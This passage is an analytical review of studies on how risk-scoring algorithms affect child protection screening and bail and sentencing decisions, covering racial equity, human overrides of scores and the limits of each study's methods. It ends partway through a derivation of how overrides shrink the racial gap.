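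The results are less favourable for equity. Missed cases were 1.5 percentage points more common among reports about Black children than among reports about white children, both before and after the tool was introduced, and the ratio between the two rates rose from 2.0 to 2.3. False positives, measured as investigations that confirmed nothing, also fall automatically when screeners investigate fewer reports. For reports about Black children, the 4-point drop in investigations is almost as large as the 4.6-point drop in false positives. Reports about white children were investigated almost as often as before, so the drop in their false positives must come mainly from investigators confirming more allegations.

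Removal is also a weak measure of harm, because the agency plays a large part in deciding who is removed. A child whose report is closed counts as missed only if someone contacts the agency again, an investigator finds grounds for removal and a court agrees. If a child is hurt and nobody calls, the screener's decision to close the report counts as correct. Any racial bias in reporting or removals will distort the count of mistakes. Using removal as the measure also favours the tool, because removal is the outcome the tool predicts.

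The study treats removal in two incompatible ways. Its analysis of gaps counts a removal as a burden, which the tool helped to distribute more evenly, while its analysis of mistakes takes a removal as proof that the child was in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that some removals are wrong, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a comparison over time is still informative. That is reasonable if the county's removal practice was otherwise stable. The Colorado trial avoided part of the problem by using hospital records, but no Allegheny study has followed children's health this way.

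### The 2019 Stanford evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), of Stanford University, had already studied the same launch in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They compared about 31,000 children in neglect reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 in reports from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months of the tool's use, when the software gave no score if the county had no earlier record of any child in the report. Rittenhouse and colleagues include those months in the period with the tool.

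The evaluators judged an investigation accurate if the county opened a case for the family, linked the report to an existing case, or received another report about the child within 60 days. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | White children, before and after | Black children, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 43.7% → 42.9% | 53.1% → 50.3% | 9.4 → 7.4 points |
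| Of those, case opened or new report | 39.3% → 46.4% | 47.3% → 47.5% | 8.0 → 1.1 points |
| Investigated with case opened or new report, as a share of all reported children | 17% → 20% | 25% → 24% | 8 → 4 points |

The gap in the last row halved, and about two thirds of the change came from the increase among white children. The evaluators estimated that the tool and the policies introduced with it led to 24 additional accurate investigations a month, almost all involving white children. About 11 more children a month, around two thirds of them Black, had their reports closed and were then reported again, although this increase could be due to chance.

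The simple averages show that the gap in investigation rates narrowed, as Rittenhouse and colleagues found. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the monthly figures before a change and tests whether their level or slope differs afterwards. Investigation rates had been falling before the tool was launched, and faster for Black children than for white children. The decline largely stopped after the launch, most noticeably for Black children. If the decline would have continued without the tool, Black children might have faced fewer investigations than they did, and the gap might have narrowed further.

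The two studies therefore differ on the parallel trends assumption. Rittenhouse and colleagues have data from 2010 and see no steady narrowing before the launch, while the evaluators' series begins in August 2013. A three-year trend is less reliable than a six-year one and might not have continued. But if there was a trend, comparing averages before and after the launch would include part of it in the tool's estimated effect.

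The two studies also disagree about what else changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch was unrelated to any other change in how the county screened reports. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes that accompanied the tool's full introduction. Before then, screeners had to arrange a home visit before closing a report if a child in the household was under 7, and the county lowered that age to 4. It also began requiring visits for families with four or more reports in two years and no investigation. Screeners took on a larger role in recommending decisions to their supervisors. Any of these changes could have affected Black and white families differently.

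The studies also reached different conclusions about consistency. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 screeners who had each handled at least 20 reports in each period, and found that the racial gap varied much less among screeners once they had the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied 11 screeners with at least 350 reports each in each period and found no significant change in the consistency of their decisions. A screener with 20 reports can have a large racial gap by chance, and 11 screeners are too few to reveal a moderate change.

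NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless investigations and removals, objects to the evaluators' measure of accuracy. Investigators know that the county uses a celebrated algorithm and that it probably influenced the decision to send them to the home, so they may be reluctant to conclude that nothing is wrong. If so, opened cases would increase even if screeners chose families no better than before. The same objection applies to the removal results. The control group of abuse cases would not solve the problem, because investigators know that the law, rather than the tool, requires them to investigate those cases.

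### Whether more intervention in one group is an equity gain

The Stanford figures imply about 27 more investigations that the evaluators counted as accurate per 1,000 white children reported, and about 12 fewer per 1,000 Black children reported. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends mostly on what happened to those 27 white children.

The change is an improvement if these white children were in danger and the county's help made them safer. Screeners would then have been overlooking white children who needed protection, as the Michigan research suggested, and the tool would have helped correct this. False negatives fell by 22% for white children's reports and 11% for Black children's, which is consistent with that explanation. On this view, a group that more often goes without protection should receive more intervention.

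NCCPR argues that the gap narrowed "in the worst possible way". It says that an investigation can traumatise a child even if the child stays at home, and that supervising more white families does not help Black families. The group wants agencies to treat Black families more like they already treat white families. It compares the county's result to that of an agency that shortens its average foster care stay by removing thousands more children for a few days each.

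Both arguments are sound if their premises are true, but neither study measured whether opening a case helped the child. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that a smaller gap in investigations could mean a larger gap in protection, because nobody knows each group's true rate of maltreatment. If Black children are in danger more often, investigation rates could become more equal while more of those children went without help. An auditor should therefore report each group's rates before and after the change, as well as the gap, and look for evidence about the people whose treatment changed. The Allegheny figures alone show only that intervention became more equal across groups, which is an equity gain only if the added intervention did more good than harm.

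### Tools used during investigations in 121 counties

A study of one county may reflect that county's rules and staff. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. These counties used their tools after the screening decision. In 116 of them, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which predicts whether an investigator will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. A predicted chance above 50% usually prompts the caseworker to review the case more closely and a supervisor to review it separately.

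Eiermann matched children investigated in the year after a county adopted its tool with similar children from the year before. The matched children shared the same county, race, gender, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment, and were close in age and month of report. He did not use counties without tools as a control group because he judged them too different. The design therefore assumes that, apart from the tool and the factors he adjusted for (funding, poverty, caseloads and steady trends), nothing changed how similar children in the same county were treated over those two years.

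| Children investigated | Change in confirmed maltreatment, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Black | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hispanic | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Highest-risk tenth | +2.1 | 0.7 |

Investigators confirm maltreatment in about a fifth of cases, so the overall change is a relative fall of about 4%. Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children but not among white children. That does not establish that the gap between Black and white children narrowed, because the estimates for those two groups differ by only 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.4.

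One robustness check weakens the result further. Eiermann repeated the analysis using only the third to tenth months after adoption, to allow for training and for investigations already under way. The estimate for Black children was then zero, and confirmations among white children rose by 1.0 point, so any narrowing of the gap between Black and white children would again have come from more intervention with white families. The fall for Hispanic children remained at 1.2 points, but a placebo test raises doubts about it. When Eiermann treated each county as if it had adopted its tool a year earlier, confirmations among Hispanic children appeared to rise by 1.3 points, so their rate could change that much without a tool.

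The finding about poor children is indirect. The companies' scores are proprietary, so Eiermann built his own risk model, in which earlier confirmed maltreatment and neglect were the strongest predictors. Confirmations rose in the tenth of children with the highest predicted risk, who were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance. He infers that the tools shifted intervention towards poor families, which may be true, but he did not estimate the effect for poor and better-off children separately. A working tool would also produce this increase if those children were in greater danger. Because the agency itself decides whether to confirm maltreatment, the data cannot show whether investigators corrected past mistakes or made new ones.

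The tools also did not reduce repeated maltreatment, one of their main purposes. Confirmations of further maltreatment within 12 months rose by 1.3 points, but they rose by the same amount in the placebo test, so the tools probably did not cause the increase.

### Scores shown only in the morning

A software limitation in a large county in the western United States created conditions closer to an experiment. Teams there met in the morning and the afternoon to decide which reports to investigate, but from December 2021 the system could display a risk score only in the morning meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, collected about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report.

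Haim and Vaithianathan describe small effects. With access to the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the cases they accepted to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They were no more likely to investigate high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the scores or stopped paying attention to them.

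A difference-in-differences study would suit this setting. It would assume that the gap between morning and afternoon decisions would have stayed the same without the tool, so the estimate requires the gap from before the launch. In a sample from after the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, a gap of 11 points. If the gap had been 15 points before, the tool reduced investigations by 4 points, and if it had been 7 points, the tool increased them by 4. The times recorded in the older data were too unreliable to tell morning meetings from afternoon ones. The researchers call their design difference-in-differences in the abstract, but acknowledge in their limitations that this problem made such an estimate impossible.

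The remaining evidence compares teams that saw different cases, adjusting for the supervisor, date, allegation and other details. The main regressions use 6,845 or about 22,800 of the records, and the results depend on which adjustments are made. In the most fully adjusted analysis of access to the score, investigations of the lowest-risk reports fell by 3.7 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Informal assessments of those reports also fell, by 4.9 points, which does not fit the claimed shift towards informal assessment.

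The study offers almost no evidence about equity. Haim and Vaithianathan do not report effects by race, and race is missing from the records of 44% of children. Fewer investigations of low-risk families would mean less surveillance, but we don't know which families avoided investigation.

The contrast with Allegheny County may be due more to the rules for using the score than to the model. The western county told staff to treat the score as one more piece of information and set no default. In Allegheny County, the largest and most lasting change in the gap occurred where the score triggered a default. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without a default may have different effects. Haim and Vaithianathan propose that agencies consider a similar rule, under which a team would have to give reasons for closing a high-risk report. Such a rule would increase a tool's influence on decisions,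 including the effect of any flaws in its scores.

### Who evaluated the tools

The strongest claim that a tool narrowed racial gaps comes from the study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. The last two developed the tool under contract and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, along with interests in a data consulting company and grants for research on similar tools. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings, which Stanford Law School partly funded.

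Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did not build the tool, but they evaluated it under contract for the county and depended on the county for data. They found no large or consistent differences between racial groups in the tool's effects. Eiermann, a sociologist at Duke University, used national records that other researchers can request, and published his code. Because he worked independently, he could not see the scores that caseworkers used.

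A result can be right even if the tool's developers helped produce it, and developers sometimes publish weak effects, as the western county study shows. Their involvement matters most where reasonable researchers could make different choices, such as which years to include or whether to adjust for an earlier trend. Outside researchers can apply to Allegheny County for the data and could test whether the narrowing remains after adjusting for the decline in investigations before 2016, the new rules on home visits, and the months when many children had no score.

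## Bail and sentencing: simulations against field results

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home and whether they must first deposit money, known as cash bail. Simulations on past records predicted that algorithms could make these decisions much safer and fairer. Courts that gave judges risk scores mostly saw modest changes in decisions and little improvement in outcomes.

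### The promise in New York's records

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a machine-learning model trained on arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. The model used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not their race, to predict whether they would miss court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

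Because of selective labels, the researchers could not see what jailed defendants would have done. They partly addressed this by comparing lenient and stricter judges who received similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court, while stricter judges release 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. The researchers can start with the 90 people the lenient judges released and simulate jailing the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If court records show that 7 of those 10 missed court, the algorithm releases 80 people, as the stricter judges did, but 11 miss court instead of 14.

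This comparison uses only observed behaviour, because the algorithm jails only people whom a judge released. For the paper's headline results, the algorithm chose from all defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how those whom judges had jailed would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates, which the paper counts as crime) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

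The equity gains depended on how the city used the algorithm. If it had jailed as many people as the judges did but picked the riskiest, the Black share of those jailed would have risen slightly, from 57% to 60%. When the researchers required equal release rates for every racial group, crime would still have fallen by 23%, which suggests that a city could get nearly all of the safety gain and also narrow the racial gap. The simulation assumed that the algorithm's choices would take effect, but in real courts the judge decides.

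### Kentucky: a change that wore off

Kentucky has calculated risk scores for defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score and recommended against money bail for people with low or moderate scores. Law professor Megan Stevenson studied the change using more than a million criminal cases. Her abstract appears in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017).

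The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the law raised pretrial release by only 4 percentage points, compared with 37 if judges had followed the tool. Many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased, so the state did not get the combination of fewer people in jail and no more crime that the simulation had predicted.

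Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention after she accounted for differences in regional trends. That adjustment matters in a state where most Black residents live in a few urban counties. When judges in mostly white counties respond more strongly to a law, the statewide gap widens even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

The economist Alex Albright studied how judges in Kentucky responded to the law, which added a recommendation to the scores they already had before 2011. Albright compared cases below the cutoff for the recommendation with cases above it, before and after June 2011. Lenient bail for lower-risk defendants rose by about 50%. The recommendation should have changed nothing if judges used the software only to predict misconduct, because it added no new prediction.

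Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but Albright argues that the judge faces less severe consequences when the release followed official advice. At the same score, however, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often when the defendant was Black.

Such overrides can widen a gap between groups even when both groups benefit. Suppose that, at a given score, judges spare 30% of both Black and white defendants from money bail. After the recommendation is introduced, they spare 50% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants. Both groups are better off, but the lenient score helped Black defendants less, which created an 8-point gap. A difference in overrides does not prove discrimination, because defendants with the same score may differ in true risk and judges see details of the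 case that the software does not.

### Virginia: risk against mercy

Since 2002, judges in Virginia have received a risk score when sentencing many people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud. In sentencing, the judge must weigh what someone deserves as well as what they might do next. A low score comes with a recommendation to keep the person out of prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the change, and sentences for people who scored just above or just below the cutoff for that recommendation.

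In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. The state had adopted the tool partly to reduce its prison population, but they detected neither a fall in incarceration nor a gain in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less as time passed.

Judges' treatment of young people explains much of the result. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score. But judges have long regarded it as a reason for mercy because they see young people as less to blame, so they gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that if judges knowingly release some high-risk people for other reasons, a researcher whose simulation measures only reoffending will count mercy as a mistake and overestimate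 how much an algorithm could improve decisions.

The objection is weaker against the New York study than it may seem. Judges setting bail there were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, and the simulated gains held for every category of crime, including violent crime. A judge who spares a teenager from jail may still have a defensible aim, though not the one the law had set.

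A summary of the Virginia study in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) reports racial disparities both in the risk score and in how judges applied it. Following the score strictly would have removed only the disparities that judges added.

*Judging Risk*, a study in the *California Law Review*, found from Virginia's sentencing data that judges varied greatly in how they used the tool. The judges it surveyed were also divided in their opinions of it. The effect of a score on a defendant therefore depends partly on which judge reads it.

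### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history, and a local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the court commissioner acting as judge saw the PSA before choosing between cash bail and release on a signature with no deposit.

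The most detailed analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues published in final form in September 2025. It covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the trial's cases. The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when given it (standard error 2.0). The share of mistakes was essentially unchanged when needless cash bail and releases followed by a new crime were counted equally, and there was no significant effect for white or non-white defendants.

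The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. The trial data allow only a range of estimates, but the PSA would clearly have required cash bail more often than the judge from people who would not have committed a new crime. This held for non-white defendants and for men. For non-white defendants, the PSA would also have made more mistakes overall than the judge. An earlier preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes overall when the outcome was violent crime.

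Deciding which kind of mistake matters more is a value judgement, so the researchers tested a wide range of weights. The judge alone did better than the PSA alone if a needless cash bail order counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. The results were inconclusive at lower weights, and they did not show the PSA alone doing better at any weight.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the same facts about each defendant that the PSA uses and asked whether to impose cash bail. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in every group and would have led to more needless cash bail, with no clear reduction in missed crimes. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 wasn't trained for this task and had no information about the hearing, and much more capable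 models have appeared since. But it does suggest that an agency can't assume a general-purpose model will be lenient or accurate just because its answers sound reasonable.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported on the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA changed some decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released on a signature fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the PSA was available and 27% when it was not, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

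Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Second, cash bail seemed to deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much crime, because the judge's decision had so little effect on it.

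The trial has a weakness too, because the prosecution and defence lawyers also saw the PSA. It could therefore have affected defendants in ways other than through the judge's decision. For example, a defence lawyer might have warned a client with a high score to be careful.

### Utah: the same score with harsher judges

A newer trial avoids that problem, because judges in four Utah counties make their first bail decisions on paper, without a hearing or lawyers. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests there. The PSA's ratings work the same way wherever they are used, but each place has its own formula for turning them into a recommendation. The Utah judges behaved very differently from those in Dane County. The table, calculated from the counts in the two studies, shows how often judges decided against the recommendation when they had not seen it and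 when they had.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge required cash bail | 15% → 11% | 80% → 72% |
| Tool recommended against release, judge released | 57% → 48% | 15% → 16% |
| Judge disagreed with the tool, all cases | 30% → 24% | 58% → 52% |

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and far more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah. If an agency copied the PSA from one state to the other, its recommendations would push judges in the opposite direction. Utah judges mostly rejected advice to release, which fits Albright's idea that judges fear the visible mistake of releasing someone who reoffends. But the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, mostly rejected advice to impose cash bail, so that fear cannot explain every override.

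Randomisation makes it possible to estimate how good the additional releases were, using the subtraction method described earlier. Per 1,000 defendants in Utah, the published percentages imply:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 183 | 236 | +53 |
| of whom had no new arrest or citation within two years | 161 | 206 | +45 |
| of whom had one | 22 | 30 | +8 |

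Using the PSA spared about 45 people an unnecessary cash bail order but led to 8 more releases that ended in a new arrest or citation. Those 8 people might have been arrested even with cash bail. If both kinds of mistake count equally, decisions improved because judges released more people. There is no sign that judges got better at predicting who would have a new arrest or citation. About 16% of the additional people released had one, roughly the rate among all defendants in the trial, so releasing a few more people at random could have had a similar effect.

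Imai and colleagues vary the weight given to cash bail, new crimes and regret over ordering bail needlessly. Decisions made with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) look better than those made without it when avoiding cash bail is given a high weight, but the result is ambiguous for other values. They also argue that courts should stop treating high risk as a reason to intervene. A risk score predicts what someone will do if released, but some high-risk people would reoffend whatever the judge decided, and cash bail might make others more likely to reoffend. Their proposed "triage score" would account for the outcome under each decision. Their main results combine all defendants, so they do not show whether the additional releases narrowed the racial gap.

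### Why the promised gains did not appear

The simplest explanation for the gap between simulations and field results is that judges only partly follow the algorithm. In Kentucky, the release rate rose by 4 percentage points, 11% of the 37-point rise that full compliance would have produced. In Dane County, seeing the PSA removed 19% of the judge's disagreements with it. The figure in Utah was 10%. If judges move only 10% to 20% of the way towards an algorithm's choices, and the cases they change are typical, they will get about 10% to 20% of its benefit.

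With such limited compliance, the 24.7% cut in crime in the New York simulation would shrink to between 2% and 5%. A trial the size of Dane County's could not reliably detect it. With roughly 4,700 cases and about 27% of defendants committing a new crime, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, and a 5% cut would be 1.4 points. The trial's result therefore rules out a large benefit from giving judges this score, but it cannot distinguish a benefit this small from none.

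Judges' choices about when to follow the score can improve or worsen the result. If they override it mainly when they know something important that it leaves out, they keep most of its benefit and add the benefit of their own knowledge. The Colorado child protection teams may have done this. If they override it for reasons unrelated to risk, they lose some of the benefit, and if those reasons vary with the defendant's group, they add a disparity that the simulation would not show.

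Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) showed how strong this effect could be in an experiment with hypothetical cases. They gave judges a description of a defendant, sometimes with an estimate of the chance of reoffending. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* summarises the results.

| Chance that the judge would choose incarceration | Without the risk estimate | With it |
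|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were about 14 points more lenient towards the poor defendant without the estimate, and 17 points harsher with it. They may have seen poverty as a reason for sympathy until the estimate prompted them to see it as a sign of danger. The effect may be smaller in a real courtroom, because judges there have more information and more at stake.

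A new tool's influence can also weaken over time. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits within five years, and Virginia's seemed to rely on scores less, much as the effects faded among child protection teams in the western county. A study that stops after a few months can therefore overstate a tool's lasting benefit or harm.

### Would a better tool have worked?

Defenders of algorithms can reply that none of these field studies tested anything like the New York model, which learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of local cases. Kentucky's 2011 score assigned fixed points to a short list of characteristics, and the PSA applies the same rules to nine facts everywhere. The weak link between scores and defendants' behaviour in Dane County supports this reply, since judges gain little by following a score that barely separates safe defendants from risky ones.

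The current system also makes many errors that a well-built tool could correct. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the New York study, argues in a later paper that courts treat similar defendants differently depending on the judge and the day, and that judges jail many low-risk people while releasing high-risk ones.

The way courts introduce a tool probably also matters. Judges in these studies could disregard the advice, and *Judging Risk* points out that criminal justice lacks the detailed rules on using risk assessments that exist in other areas of law. Results from a large Texas county are more encouraging. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, an earlier version of Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), found that after the county adopted a score, judges released more people without requiring money and fewer stayed in jail. Poor defendants seemed to benefit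 most. Violent reoffending did not rise, though other crime may have increased slightly. Still, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Better predictions would help with only some of these problems. Virginia judges would still be unwilling to send more teenagers to prison, and cash bail would deter no more people than it does now. Stricter rules would bring decisions closer to the simulation, but in Dane County they would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. A court that wants the gains from New York would have to test an equally good model with its own judges and record each override, along with the defendant's group and the outcome.

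## How child protection workers use and override the scores

A tool may leave an agency's average decisions unchanged because staff ignore the score, or because they look at it and disagree. It may also lead them to investigate some families they would otherwise have left alone and leave alone others they would have investigated, so that the changes cancel out. Comparing decisions with and without the tool cannot separate these explanations, but researchers can sometimes do so if they listen to staff at work or know which score staff saw.

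### What teams said in Douglas County

During its randomised trial, Douglas County videotaped the meetings where teams decided which reports to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Some teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The county told these teams to discuss each report first, then look up the score and consider it before making a final decision.

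Workers welcomed very high or very low scores that matched their own view, and did not question them. If a team wanted to close a report and the score was low, someone would say that the score made sense, and the team moved on. Middling scores frustrated workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores "useless". The screen also showed how many children at each score were later removed. A team could have used this to choose a cutoff, but workers discussed only the score itself.

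When a score surprised them, workers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the report. One correct criticism was that the model did not use the current allegation, so a newly injured child from a family with no history could get a very low score. But some workers also wrongly expected the score to rise if a parent had a criminal record, which this model did not use. Workers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

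Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both changes led to more intervention. One team was about to close a report of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16 and took another look at cuts that might have come from scratching. Another planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team asked the colleagues handling that case to look into the new concerns.

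The researchers also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, but the estimate was imprecise. A 10-point higher score could be associated with anything from 63% lower to 79% higher odds of an investigation (95% confidence interval). The transcripts are better evidence, although they come from the tool's early days in one county, and workers knew researchers were watching. They also don't show whether teams treated the scores of different racial groups differently. But if scores hardly ever change decisions, a tool can do little to widen or narrow a gap in investigations.

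### When the software showed the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County allowed researchers to study how staff respond to wrong scores. During the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model sometimes calculated a score without part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most errors were small, but some changed whether a report was labelled "mandatory". Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with that label.

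| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, corrected score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, corrected score the same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all reports | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |

Screeners did not just follow the displayed score. They sent reports that should have carried the mandatory label for investigation about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions supported the screeners' judgement. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators, who do not see the score, accepted more than half of those whose displayed score was too low for services, compared with 15% of the others.

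Screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing that a score was wrong. They could still open the family's records, which contained the information missing from the calculation, so a screener who read the records and ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underrated reports.

Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct scores. Wrongly labelled reports had a 57% chance of investigation, compared with about 45% for all reports in the study. Many of them probably had corrected scores just below the cutoff, so the label may not explain the whole difference. But human review seems to have done more to protect children whose risk the software understated than to protect families from unnecessary investigations.

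It is also unclear how much the displayed scores changed decisions. After the launch, the county investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. If the displayed scores had caused this increase, it should have been smaller for reports whose displayed scores were wrongly low, but there was no clear sign of this. The researchers attribute the increase to the tool because they saw no change in county policy or in the types of calls at the time, though Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several policy changes.

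De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped, because these screeners had learned to make decisions before they had a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that the decisions of less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without the tool. An agency could therefore lose some of its protection against bad scores as experienced staff leave, even if the software and rules stay the same.

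The fault study found little change in equity. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, investigations increased for both groups, and the investigation rate did not appear to depend on poverty in the family's neighbourhood.

### If the score had decided alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule to investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. They calculated that screeners following the rule would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was 9 points.

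County officials then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including identification numbers that mixed up different children, and supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations with these results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
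|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, cutoff of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, "mandatory" reports only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The main finding held, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The score alone was more accurate than staff with the tool in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the new one (48.4% against 50.4%). Both analyses judged accuracy by whether a child was later reported again or removed from home, outcomes that the decision itself can affect. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show whether the score alone or staff with the tool were more accurate.

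The size of the gap also depends on the cutoff in the hypothetical score-only rule. With the corrected data, a cutoff of 15 would mean investigating 58% of all children, while staff investigated about 47% of the Black and white children. The score-only gap is smaller at the stricter mandatory cutoff, though still larger than the gap in staff decisions.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the Allegheny comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county did not design the tool to work without human supervision. Allegheny County DHS likewise says the tool is meant to "support, not replace, professional judgment". They are right that the comparison can't show whether introducing the tool changed the gap. To learn that, an auditor has to compare the first two rows of the table. They show a small reduction, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, which other changes in the county could explain. Rittenhouse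 and colleagues found a larger reduction over a longer period.

But the comparison still matters if an agency is considering automation or a rule that makes the score harder to override. Cheng and colleagues cite critics who fear that agencies will eventually automate these decisions to save money.

### Why overrides made the gap smaller

Figures from the original analysis suggest that staff narrowed the gap without giving Black families the benefit of the doubt more often.

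| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 or more | 71% | 51% |
| of whom staff closed the report | 31% | 35% |
| Score below 15 | 29% | 49% |
| of whom staff investigated | 45% | 40% |

In both score ranges, staff were somewhat more likely to investigate Black children than white children. The gap in investigation rates still shrank because more Black children had high scores that staff could override, and more white children had low ones.

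To see how this works, suppose staff close a share *c* of high-scoring reports and investigate a share *a* of low-scoring ones, and that both shares are the same for each racial group. Then:

Gap in investigations = gap in high scores × (1 − c − a)

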